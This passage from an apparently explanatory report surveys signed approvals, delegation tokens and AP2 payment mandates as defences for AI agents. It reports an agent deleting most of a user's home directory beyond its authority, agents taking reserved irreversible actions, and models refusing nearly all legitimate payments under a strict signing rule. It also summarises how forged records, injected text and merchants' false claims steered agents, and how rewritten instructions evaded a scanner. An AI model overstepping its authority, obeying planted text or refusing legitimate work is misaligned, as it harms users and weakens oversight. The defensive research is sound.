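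The experiment also assumed an honest orchestrator and uncompromised signing code, and it included no flagship model. A stronger model would probably write better lists, but it would also break fewer rules without one, so checking could help less in normal runs. The injection results give little reason to expect that greater capability alone would solve the problem. GPT-5.6-luna made almost no mistakes in normal runs, but a single added line corrupted all 12 of its manifests, and 9 of the 12 runs ended in an unsafe commit.

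## Signed approvals and delegations checked before a tool acts

A manifest records what a user asked for, but many actions also need someone's permission, such as a manager's approval of an expense. An agent can present a signed approval for the tool to check before acting. In recent experiments, such checks stopped every action that lacked a valid approval. They did not stop false approvals signed with the right keys, and one model under a two-signature rule rarely acted, even when the claims were true.

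### Who delivers, who approves and who pays

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, start from a $100 expense claim. The company's records show that nobody has approved it, but an agent receives a message claiming that somebody has. Whether the money goes out depends on three separate arrangements:

- which agents can pass messages to which others
- which people or services may approve the payment, alone or together
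- which agents can call the payment tool, and whether the tool checks the approval before it pays

Forwarding an approval does not give an agent the right to sign one. The executor, the agent that calls the payment tool, can request the payment but may have no authority to decide whether it is justified. One agent can hold several of these roles, but the company has to grant each one separately. If a wrong payment goes out, separating the roles also helps the company determine whether a relay changed the message, a signer approved something false, or the tool paid without checking.

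### The tool's check

Zhu and colleagues use the word proof for the set of signed statements that an agent submits with its request. The tool accepts a proof π if

Bind(π) and Fresh(π) and Q ⊆ S(π) for some qualified group Q.

Bind checks that the statements refer to this claim, expense, version of the record and action, and Fresh checks their time limits. S(π) is the set of different signers whose signatures verify, and a qualified group is any set of signers whose joint approval is enough. If the company accepts any two of the manager, the accountant and the budget holder, each pair is a qualified group. Two signatures from the manager fail the check because the same signer counts only once.

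Ordinary code in the tool does all of this checking. The executor may see a description of the proof, but it cannot verify a signature from that description.

### The authority cut

Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers whose compromise allows a valid approval of a false claim. It equals the size of the smallest group whose signatures are enough for approval. The cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the company requires two named signers or accepts any two of three. The idea is old in cryptography and accounting, and Zhu and colleagues claim only to have applied it to agents.

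The cut is a count, so the risk still depends on how likely each compromise is. Assume that an attacker gains control of each key with probability p, independently of the others. Under the two-of-three rule, the attacker succeeds with exactly two keys, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or with all three, which has probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.01:

| Rule | Authority cut | Chance of a valid false approval | Value |
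|---|---|---|---|
| One named signer | 1 | p | 1% |
| Two named signers | 2 | p² | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 3p² − 2p³ | about 0.03% |

The rule with two named signers and the two-of-three rule have the same cut, but the two-of-three rule is about three times as risky because the attacker can choose among three pairs. Its advantage is that work can continue when one signer is away. If each signer is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, again independently, the rule with two named signers delays 9.75 per cent of genuine claims and the two-of-three rule delays only about 0.7 per cent.

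All of this gain depends on the keys being under separate control. If the three keys sit on one server that an attacker breaks into with probability 0.01, the chance of a false approval is back at 1 per cent. It is also 1 per cent, or slightly more, if one administrator looks after two of the three keys. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that one fault exposes all the keys raises the total from 0.03 to about 0.13 per cent.

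Zhu and colleagues assume that the signers' keys are independent and that honest signers do not approve unsupported false claims. The second assumption is demanding when the signers are agents. Three agents could hold separate keys and still run on the same model. If they all read the same forged receipt, they might all sign, and the attacker would have a valid proof without access to any key.

### What the models requested and what the tool did

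To test the tool's check, Zhu and colleagues wrote tasks in pairs. The executor saw the same text in both versions, but a hidden record made the claim true in one and false in the other. The executor could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. One study used 48 tasks and four models. Each model faced 240 cases in which the claim was false and the proof invalid.

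| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The tool refused every invalid proof and the executor had no other way to act, so the zeros in the last column confirm only that the program worked as written. The main finding is that Nemotron and Llama requested the action in more than half of the cases. A tool that paid on request would have paid each time. In the error account, c equals 1 whatever the model does, because the tool's check always runs before the action.

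After each of the 257 refusals, the executor received the correct record and another turn, and it always chose a safe step. This was an easy test because the correct record contained the answer.

In another 30 tasks, the team gave the models proofs with ten kinds of defect. Only a resent old proof made at least three models clearly more cautious. It lowered requests by 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron, but by only 3.3 for Llama. A model can detect an old date from the text it reads, but only the tool can detect an invalid signature.

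The route a message took mattered little when its wording stayed the same. Over 120 tasks, none of the 27 comparisons between routes reached the ten-point difference that the team had defined in advance as large. When relays could rewrite the message, the effect of the route differed between models. In one signing arrangement, switching routes cut completed actions on false claims by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude, raised them by 6.7 for Llama and left Nemotron unchanged. Even with rewriting, at least 97.5 per cent of the proofs were still valid on arrival, helped by a fixed format for forwarding.

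### Models rely more on some authenticated claims

An agent that knows a claim has passed a check may become less careful about it. Zhu and colleagues found some evidence of this in a 24-task study, though only the results for Claude and Nemotron met their quality rules. Adding an authenticated delegation to a false claim raised the rate of requests by 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points for Claude and by 33.3 to 37.5 points for Nemotron. The increases for true claims differed from these by at most 4.2 points, so the models became more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

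They could hardly have become better at it, because both versions of a task used the same text. Whether the extra willingness is harmful depends on how many authenticated claims are false. If willingness rises by 40 points and 50 of 1,000 claims are false, an agent would take 380 more correct actions and 20 more wrong ones. The company would be worse off if a wrong payment costs more than 19 times what a correct one is worth.

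That study combined proof of identity with delegated authority, so either could have caused the increase. A later study, with 60 tasks and three models, tested a verified identity without delegated authority. Claude never requested the action, with or without the identity, and Llama requested it for 98.3 per cent of false claims either way. Nemotron's requests fell from 50.0 per cent to zero on false claims, but also from 56.7 per cent to zero on true ones, so it had apparently become more reluctant in general. Metadata that conferred no authority, meant as a neutral control, raised Nemotron's requests to 83.3 per cent for true and false claims alike. Its response to the verified identity may therefore have had little to do with identity. The two studies suggest that marks of authentication can change how readily a model acts, in a direction that is hard to predict for a new model.

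### A rule that stopped nearly everything

Another study varied the signing rule and the number of compromised signers. Claude never requested the action on a false claim when the attacker had too few keys for a valid proof. When the attacker had enough keys, Claude's request rate rose to 40.0 per cent with one signer and 33.3 per cent with two named signers, but only to 3.3 per cent under the two-of-three rule.

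Under the two-of-three rule, Claude acted on few false claims, but it also acted on only 0.8 per cent of true ones. A company using this rule would make few false payments because it would make hardly any payments. The team notes that the rule may make the system less useful but doesn't explain why it had this effect. Calculating how many keys an attacker needs would not have revealed the problem, since that calculation covers only the approvals an attacker can produce.

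Nemotron made the opposite error, requesting the action in 40 to 50 per cent of false cases when no signer was compromised and no valid proof of the claim could exist.

### Excluded models and an abandoned test

The paper's clearest result comes from a single model, Llama, which went through 80 tasks under the three signing rules. The system carried out every false action when enough signers were compromised to satisfy the rule, and none when too few were. It also completed every true action.

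Llama was the only model in the study because Claude and Nemotron had failed a pilot. Their answers were in the correct format, but they did not behave as the entry test required, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test excluded well-formed answers for being cautious. Because the test admitted only models willing to act on a valid proof, it is unsurprising that Llama did so in the study. Llama's perfect record below the cut also doesn't show that it is cautious in general, because it often acted on unsigned claims and invalid proofs in the other studies.

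The team planned a further test that would take messages through delivery, approval and execution in one workflow, but discarded the results after an audit found that the forwarding agents had broken the required message format. The original checks had missed this because they covered only the executor's output. The team's evidence therefore covers each stage separately, on artificial tasks, and does not show how errors at one stage affect the next.

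### An attacker with the signing key

In all these tests, the proof was the tool's only defence. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) added a second check that doesn't depend on the approver. In their pipeline, a supervisor passed on tasks, a researcher retrieved documents, a validator reviewed the request and an executor acted on a database of email records. The executor could act only if it had a signed token, valid once and for one task, and a separate program had looked up the policy and confirmed that it allowed the action.

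The team prepared 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran them three times. In the main attack, it replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything and signed the tokens with the real secret. This setup again guaranteed that the attack would bypass the review in every trial. Every unsafe action went through without the two checks, and none did with both in place.

The team then ran the attack with one check at a time. The token alone gave the same results as no protection, and the policy program alone gave the same results as both checks together. These results were inevitable, because an attacker who holds the secret can sign anything. The demonstration is still useful to anyone who relies on signed approvals, since attackers do steal signing keys. The team left out the case of an attacker without the secret, in which the token should help.

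How much the policy program protects depends on the policy. The team derived the first version from the same labels it used to score the results, so a perfect score was certain. The second version was a short list of actions and the data each could touch, handwritten without the labels, and it also let no unsafe action through. But the same team wrote both the tasks and the list, and the list agreed with the labels in all 60 cases. A real company's policy would have gaps, and an attacker with the key could use any action the policy allowed.

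The second attack needed no key. The researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval, with a confidence score and a claim about its origin. The validator, running on an open Google model, gemma4:31b, approved none of the unsafe tasks, even without the other checks, but the forged approval also led it to refuse 49.1 per cent of the legitimate tasks. Safin and colleagues then added a call to the same model to remove claims of prior approval before the review. These refusals fell to 7.4 per cent. The validator now approved about 4 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks blocked all of them.

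### Records that only look official

The forgery in that experiment was conspicuous. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted more plausible ones in a store of fictional records and asked agents 180 questions that the records answered. One forgery was a note, attributed to a senior archivist, stating that earlier readers had misunderstood a record. Another was a false correction notice, and a third attack combined several false documents. Their experiment used no keys or signatures, and the genuine record stayed in place.

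Most of the forgeries were dated earlier than the records they supposedly corrected and lacked the accession line (a catalogue entry) found on every genuine record. The table shows how many of the 180 answers followed the forgery. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 either read the files itself or had to send the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 to read them. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol sent the weaker GPT-5.6-terra to read them.

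| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker sub-agent reads | Equally strong sub-agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | 180 | not tested |
| Claude Code, notice without giveaways | 175 | 173 | not tested |
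| Codex, notice without giveaways | 180 | 180 | not tested |

Wang and Mannby emphasise the first three rows, in which the system was about as easy to fool as its weaker reader, or somewhat harder. They conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. The other rows are just as relevant to signatures, because they show that careful reading exposes a forgery only when the forger has made a mistake that the reader can see. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the correction notice almost every time, even with the giveaways left in. Without them, both strong models accepted it nearly always, and delegating made no difference.

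A forger without the key could not supply a valid signature, and ordinary code would detect its absence every time. But the result of the check has to reach the agent that decides. When Opus 5 read the combined documents itself, it remarked on the missing origin in all 180 runs, while the weaker sub-agent's summaries mentioned it in only 96. If a sub-agent verified signatures and reported back in prose, the result could get lost in the same way.

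Direct access to the evidence reduced errors more than a better model at the top of the chain did. In a simulated chain, five models received only a report from an agent that an attacker had misled, and they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases. Simpler remedies also reduced errors in a small test with real agent software. Of 40 answers, 15 were wrong at first, 3 were wrong when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and 1 was wrong when it was only told that the store might be unreliable.

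Safin and colleagues' policy program would not have helped here, because it never reads retrieved text. If the policy allows payments to suppliers, the program allows a payment based on a forged invoice.

### Delegation that can only narrow authority

An approval covers one action. When an agent delegates work, it also has to delegate some authority, and the tool that carries out the work must be able to check how much authority the user originally granted.

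*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens for delegating authority to an AI agent. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when that permission expires, and where a service can check whether it has been revoked. A service that receives a request can then check whom the agent represents and whether the delegation permits the request.

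The design also covers a second agent. In one example, a user asks Alice, a project management agent, for financial data, and Alice forwards the request with its limits to Bob, an accounting agent. Bob replies with a precise version that allows read-only access to one year's transactions, and only to the amount and vendor columns. The user or Alice approves this version, and the system logs it. South and colleagues want exact rules because they consider limits written in ordinary language too ambiguous to rely on alone. They concede that a model can make mistakes when translating those limits into rules and that a person reviewing the result can miss them, a weakness that signed requirement manifests share. If Alice alone approves Bob's version, no person reviews it.

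For longer chains, most proposals adopt one rule, which Xu and colleagues state plainly: an agent may copy or narrow the authority it received, but it may not create, widen or prematurely activate any. If A₀ is the set of actions the user allowed and Aₙ the set that reaches the last agent, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ.

In the toner purchase, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Permitted actions | Limit | Valid until |
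|---|---|---|---|
| Office to purchasing agent | Order toner and book its delivery | $500 | Friday |
| Purchasing agent to ordering agent | Order from one shop and book delivery | $300 | This evening |
| Ordering agent to delivery agent | Book delivery of that order | $20 | 4 p.m. today |

The ordering agent could not give the delivery agent a limit of $400, because it has only $300 itself.

Cryptography can enforce this without a call to the office at every step. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points to two existing token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, whose holders can add restrictions on their own. A Macaroon carries a tag computed with H, a hash function that takes a key. The office starts with a secret K:

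t₀ = H(K, token name)

t₁ = H(t₀, "at most $500")

t₂ = H(t₁, "at most $300")

Each agent passes on the restrictions but only the latest tag. The ordering agent has t₂, so it can add a restriction and compute t₃. To remove the $300 limit, it would need t₁, which it never received and can't work out from t₂. The office's payment service has K, so it can recompute every tag and then apply all the restrictions. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so services can check them without having the secret.

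*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, rejects any delegation that broadens the permitted actions, raises the budget or extends the expiry date. A chain has at most three delegations unless the first token sets another limit, and each delegation must include a reason. Tokens for short-lived helpers typically expire within minutes. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a verifier that starts at the last agent and works back to the source. It checks every link's signature, whether the link narrows permissions, and whether it has been revoked. The verifier never relies on earlier results, so one revoked link invalidates the chain.

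A delegation chain can pass all of these checks and still allow too much spending. Suppose the purchasing agent has $500 and gives each of two helpers a limit of $300. Both limits are lower than its own and both tokens verify, but together the helpers can spend $600. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the general point that offline narrowing can't determine which of two agents may use the last unit of a budget. *AIP* likewise treats a budget as a ceiling for each token and leaves the total to the surrounding software. Some program has to keep a running balance, which loses some of the convenience of offline checks.

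Narrowing also can't correct an initial grant that was too broad. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a language model may choose the scope, while the cryptography only prevents later expansion. If the model grants $5,000 instead of $500, every later limit can be properly narrowed and still exceed what the office wanted.

These designs are also new. Otsuka and colleagues observed in April 2026 that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that proposals for narrowing authority over several steps had not reached production. In September 2026, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* still described the approach as an intuition shared by a few early sources.

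### Authority lost and exceeded between agents

Agents in a delegation chain can exceed the authority a user gave them even without an attacker. Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had never authorised.

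In MasDrift, a benchmark of office tasks, agents had access to the tools for actions that the user had reserved. Tasks had an average of about 11 tools and three reserved actions, and nearly all the reserved actions were irreversible. A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7 per cent. In hierarchies, where supervisors passed work down to agents with tools, the rate was 11.7 per cent. Hierarchies also finished 97.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 86.1 per cent for networks of equal agents.

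The study counted a restriction as lost if it was weaker or missing when it reached the agent that acted. It counted a widened permission as a weakened restriction, so it has no separate figures for the two. More than seven in ten losses in hierarchies happened at the first hand-off, however many levels followed. Deeper hierarchies mainly gave agents more chances to act after a restriction had already been lost. They also involved more hand-offs and tool calls, so depth alone may not explain the higher rate.

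A lost restriction often did no harm if the last agent was cautious. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, restrictions were lost or weakened in 44.7 per cent of runs, but in hierarchies it took reserved actions in only 1.0 per cent of tasks. With Sol in charge and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano doing the work, the rate of reserved actions rose to 24.9 per cent, so an operator who had tested only Sol would have seen little sign of the problem.

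In one of the two defences that Xu and colleagues tested, agents passed on a permission policy that they could only narrow, as in the signed chains. This eliminated reserved actions, whereas checking each action against the user's original request only reduced them. But the narrowing chain blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the calls that the tasks required, while the check against the original request blocked at most 3.5 per cent. (A program granted every request for user confirmation in these runs, and actions taken after such a confirmation did not count as violations. The comparison therefore assumes a user who confirms only what is right.)

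The chain blocked so much because supervisors could not foresee what later agents would need and gave them too little authority. In the toner chain, an ordering agent might limit the delivery agent to $20 when delivery costs $25. The tool would be right to refuse under its rules, even though the office had allowed $500. MasDrift included no attacker, so signing the rules would not have changed these results. A signed chain needs a way for the delivery agent to ask someone with more authority for another $5.

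## Signed mandates for purchases by agents

Before an agent can pay for anything, the shop and the payment company need to know how much its user has allowed it to spend. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records this in mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. With mandates, a shop can detect a changed order and a payment company can refuse a payment over the limit. But mandates don't show whether the agent chose the right product. In tests published in 2026, a short false claim from a merchant often changed the agent's choice.

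### The parties

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, puts together the order and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant sets the final terms of the order, called the checkout, and delivers the goods.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases one for a particular purchase.
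- The merchant payment processor takes the payment.
- The trusted surface is a screen where the user sees what they are about to authorise and approves it.

One company can fill several roles. Under the specification, the shopping agent is expected to run on a language model, and every other role except the trusted surface may use one. In every role, ordinary code rather than a model must check whether a mandate is valid.

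### Two mandates, each in two forms

A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of specific goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and any card network involved. Because the two are separate, the payment companies need not see what is being bought.

Both mandates have an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which approves one final transaction. A user who is present at the end of the purchase approves the closed mandates directly. A user who wants to leave before then approves open mandates, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent that gets a copy cannot use them.

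| Record | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Merchant, when the order comes back for payment |
| Open checkout mandate | User, through the trusted surface | Merchant |
| Open payment mandate | User, through the trusted surface | Credential provider, payment processor and any card network |
| Closed checkout mandate | User if present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
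| Closed payment mandate | User if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, payment processor and any card network |

"User" in this table is a simplification, because AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key once the user has approved on the trusted surface. The merchant then has to trust that the company obtained the approval.

An open checkout mandate can list the permitted merchants and products. An open payment mandate can limit the payee, the payment method, the date and the amount. For repeated purchases it can also set a total budget B. If the agent has already made payments a₁ to aₖ, the verifier accepts a new payment a only if

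a₁ + … + aₖ + a ≤ B.

Chains of narrowing tokens lack such a running total. The mandate's total is reliable only if every verifier that accepts the mandate uses the same record of past payments.

### A purchase with a $200 limit

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* contains sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. Following the order of steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would run like this:

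1. The user asks the agent to buy the sneakers for no more than $200.
2. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair in a women's size 9 from one merchant. It also drafts an open payment mandate for up to 20,000 cents to the same merchant. The payment mandate includes a hash of the checkout mandate, which ties them together.
3. The trusted surface displays both drafts. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. They are valid for one hour, and the user can now leave.
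4. The agent puts the sneakers in a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout for one pair at a total of $199.
5. The agent signs the two closed mandates. Both contain the hash of the merchant's signed checkout, and the payment mandate also gives the amount (19,900 cents), the merchant and the card.
6. The credential provider checks the signatures, compares 19,900 with 20,000 and confirms that the payee is on the list. It then issues a payment token that works only for this purchase.
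7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant confirms that the hash matches its checkout and that the goods are the ones the user allowed.
8. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the $199. The processor and the merchant each sign a receipt.

If the merchant had asked for $205, the credential provider would have refused at step 6. It could also have called the user back to approve the higher price directly.

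This user had already chosen the exact product, so the agent had almost nothing left to decide. A user who asked for "good running shoes under $200" would need a mandate with a longer list of acceptable products, and the agent would draft that list too. As with manifests of requirements, any mistake in that list would go into the signed record unless the user noticed it on the screen.

The documentation defines payment limits in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. Two verifiers could read such a mandate differently.

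### Version 0.2 and the FIDO Alliance

The Cloud Security Alliance's October 2025 guide, *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, describes the two mandates used in the first version of AP2. A cart mandate covered purchases made with the user present, and an intent mandate, with limits such as a product category and a budget, covered purchases made in the user's absence. Version 0.2 introduced the current checkout and payment mandates, with their open and closed forms, in April 2026. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), version 0.1 dealt mainly with users who are present, and version 0.2 added the full procedure for absent users and defences against replayed mandates.

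AP2's future now depends largely on the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for passkeys, which replace passwords. On 28 April, the alliance announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework it had developed with Google (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is to review both and develop them into specifications. A second, new group is working on how users delegate tasks to agents and how agents prove whom they act for. In June, AP2's website still described standardisation as work that would continue in these groups.

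According to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines what a user has allowed and passes it between the parties, while Verifiable Intent turns the user's authorisation into evidence that others can check without relying on a company's private logs. Verifiable Intent links the user to a key, often one protected by the user's device, and states the limits on the agent. Each party sees only the information it needs. Kaushik expects card issuers to be able to check this evidence when they decide whether to approve a payment, so it could stop some payments as well as help in later disputes.

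### What the mandates prevent

Once the user has approved an order, nobody can change it without detection. Changing the price, product or quantity changes the checkout's hash, so it no longer matches the one in the closed mandates. For the same reason, a thief who copies a payment mandate can't attach it to another order.

The signed limit also holds when the agent is mistaken or under an attacker's control, provided the credential provider checks the limit. An agent could be persuaded that the sneakers are a bargain at $900, but the provider would still compare that price with the $200 limit and refuse.

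This protection is weaker across several purchases. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids an agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate before it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. This rule relies on the agent to comply, although the same document treats every agent as a potential attacker. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. If none of them tracked the purchases, a hijacked agent could buy five pairs of the sneakers within the hour and spend $995, with each payment under the limit.

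Another weak point is that AP2 relies on the merchant to compare the goods with the user's list, whereas the credential provider checks the amount and the payee. A dishonest merchant could skip the comparison. The mismatch would be discovered if the user later disputed the payment, because the dispute rules include the same check.

Mandates also make it hard for a user to deny having approved a purchase. A signature made with a key held on the user's own phone is strong evidence of approval. But if the agent's provider signed, as in the sneaker sample, the provider would need to show that the user approved.

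### The choice before the signature

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. According to AP2, the signed limits keep the damage "strictly bounded" when an agent picks a bad product. If a suitable product costs p and the limit is L, an agent steered to a more expensive but usable product wastes at most L − p, and an agent that buys something useless wastes up to L.

Small losses within the limit can still add up. Suppose agents make 1,000 purchases, each with a limit of $200, when a suitable product costs $120. If 50 of the agents meet a manipulative listing and 73 per cent of those switch to a product at $200, the users lose about $2,900 in total, even though every mandate passes every check. The 73 per cent comes from an experiment described below, and the other figures are invented.

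*Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026) was the first published attempt to manipulate AP2 agents in this way, and it tested version 0.1 of the protocol. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), that study used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes. One attack changed how the agent ranked products. In the other, a malicious user got the agent to reveal someone else's payment details. The study had no harmless runs for comparison and tested no defence, so it showed that the attacks could work but gave little indication of how often they would.

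*Beyond the Mandate*, from August 2026, examined version 0.2 more broadly. Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats across the stages of a purchase, from the first exchange of keys to the storage of receipts. They assumed that the cryptography works and that everyone follows AP2's rules for it. They considered five set-ups, from one shopping agent dealing with one merchant agent to a marketplace. Eight threats reached the "high" band of a standard risk score in at least one set-up.

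The team found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so it built its own and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight high-risk threats. The count of 48 threats depends partly on how finely the team divided similar ones, so the location of the weaknesses is a more useful result. Mandates protect the details of a transaction after signing, but product listings, tool results and messages between agents can all shape those details beforehand, so an attacker who controls one of these can influence the purchase without forging anything.

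### How often merchants' text changed a purchase

Most of the available numbers come from Louck and colleagues, who published them in September 2026. They tested the version 0.2.0 code but used the version 0.1 names for the mandates. In their experiments the user and the agent's operator were honest, and a dishonest merchant controlled only the text of its own listings.

They tried three kinds of attack. The first got the agent to look up another person's payment methods. The second got it to change the order, for example by adding an item, raising a price or redirecting the payment. The third used a false claim about the products, such as their availability, to get the agent to recommend a more expensive one. The table shows the results on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use, or on their direct successor.

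| Attack | Model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79–96% |
| Change the order | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42–69% |
| Steer the choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73%) | 63–81% |

The first two rates are for attacks that the team had already improved twice. On the same model, the first wording succeeded in 32 per cent of lookups and 14 per cent of attempts to change the order, and the second succeeded in 60 and 34 per cent. An attacker can refine an attack in the same way, but an average dishonest listing would probably succeed less often.

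The lookup attack also depended on a fault in the sample system, whose wallet service returned payment methods for any email address the agent supplied. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that a correct access check on the wallet's server would prevent the leak by refusing requests about other users. The 90 per cent therefore measures how often the model followed a bad instruction.

Steering the choice is harder to prevent because the listing contains no instruction that a model could learn to refuse. The attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23 to 73 per cent. Larger models were no safer, and the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 67 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 62 per cent after a limit on answer length was raised. It had seemed immune under the original limit, which cut off its answers before it named a product. The rate was 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.2 per cent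 for Claude Opus 5. Opus typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand or asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was really unavailable.

Other shopping systems had the same weakness. Given the false claim, the agent switched to the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials with uAgents, an agent toolkit, and in 29 of 30 with CoralOS, a marketplace for agents. Without the claim, neither switched in 30 trials. Google's consumer assistant ignored the claim in all eight trials when the team pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the claim on a web page, it followed it in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It never chose the more expensive product from a page without the claim.

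These results show that text from a merchant can change an agent's choice, but the team tested no human shoppers, so the results don't show how much worse agents are than people. A shopper who read that the cheaper product was no longer available might well buy the more expensive one too. The team also didn't have anyone review the orders on an approval screen, where a user could have noticed an extra item or a higher price. A user is less likely to notice that a merchant has steered the agent to a different product, because the product and price on the screen match the listing.

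### What A-VIP can check

Louck and colleagues also built a defence, AP2 Verified-Intent Protection (A-VIP). It compares each step of the purchase with information the system already has, and mostly leaves the merchant's text alone.

A-VIP prevents the agent from naming a user in the wallet lookup. The agent sends only its session identifier, and the wallet identifies the user from the login. The wallet then returns a short-lived token that works once, for one order and one merchant. The team used a program to check every possible sequence of events in a small model with three users, two sessions and three merchants, and found none in which the lookup attack succeeded. The model assumed that the cryptography was sound.

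For the order, A-VIP records each product, price and currency when the agent receives the listing. It later accepts a signed order only if every product was in the listing at the same price and the quantities are within the user's request. The total also has to add up. If the order contains quantities q₁, q₂, … at prices p₁, p₂, …, then

total = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …,

with tax and delivery as separate lines. The payment also has to go to the merchant that showed the product. In the team's tests, these rules caught all seven kinds of altered order.

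AP2's own limits can catch many of the attacks that A-VIP catches if the agent's developer fills them in. The team attacked AP2's sample agent for users who are present, which leaves these limits empty. The team then applied the limits from AP2's other sample agent to altered orders from 27 models. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated prices. But 597 orders with an added item passed the ceiling because the total had not changed, and only A-VIP's comparison with the listing caught them.

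A steered choice leaves no such trace, so A-VIP's rules for orders accepted all 68 orders that came from successful steering. Each contained a listed product at its listed price, as the rules require. To catch steering, A-VIP also asks the user to confirm if the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting the request. This check flagged all 68 orders, but it would miss a worthless product promoted at the lowest price or an accessory bundled into a single listed item.

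### The cost to honest purchases

Louck and colleagues report no false positives for the checks on lookups and orders, mainly because an order that matches the listing passes by definition. Their only measurement comes from the same 68 steered orders, which all matched their listings, and it is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 5.3 per cent. Real shops change prices while a customer is deciding, apply discounts at the till and round currency conversions. The team expects these adjustments to appear as separate lines, but it didn't test the checks in a working shop.

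Asking users for confirmation is more disruptive. In 24 honest requests where the more expensive product was the right one, A-VIP interrupted all 16 users who had set no budget and none of the 8 who had set one. Frequent confirmation requests also lead people to approve without reading, as NIST warned about agents in general.

According to Louck and colleagues, a stated budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. That seems too optimistic. If the agent never asks for confirmation when it has a budget, a merchant can steer it from a $120 product to a $190 one under a $200 budget, and the user won't be notified. Elsewhere they suggest that the agent would still ask for confirmation if the budget were generous, but that would bring back the interruptions. A tight budget avoids the problem, but the user has to know roughly what the product should cost.

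A-VIP includes a scanner for suspicious text as a secondary measure. The scanner wrongly blocked 6 of 50 unusual but harmless texts. When language models rewrote instructions to evade it, 79 per cent of those meant to change an order and 17 per cent of those meant to trigger a lookup got through.

### Replayed mandates and single-use numbers

Replay is a different problem from manipulation. If the merchant submitted the sneaker mandates again a few minutes later, a verifier that checked only signatures would approve a second payment. Aviv and colleagues describe earlier work on version 0.1 that found attackers could reuse mandates or move them to a different context undetected.

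The usual remedy is a nonce, a single-use number that signed manifests also carry. The verifier keeps a list of the nonces it has accepted and rejects any repeat. Each sample closed mandate in AP2's documentation contains a nonce and names the party it is meant for. Louck and colleagues also describe Zero-Trust Runtime Verification, a separate program that uses nonces to tie each mandate to the circumstances of its use. It adds about 3.8 milliseconds to a purchase.

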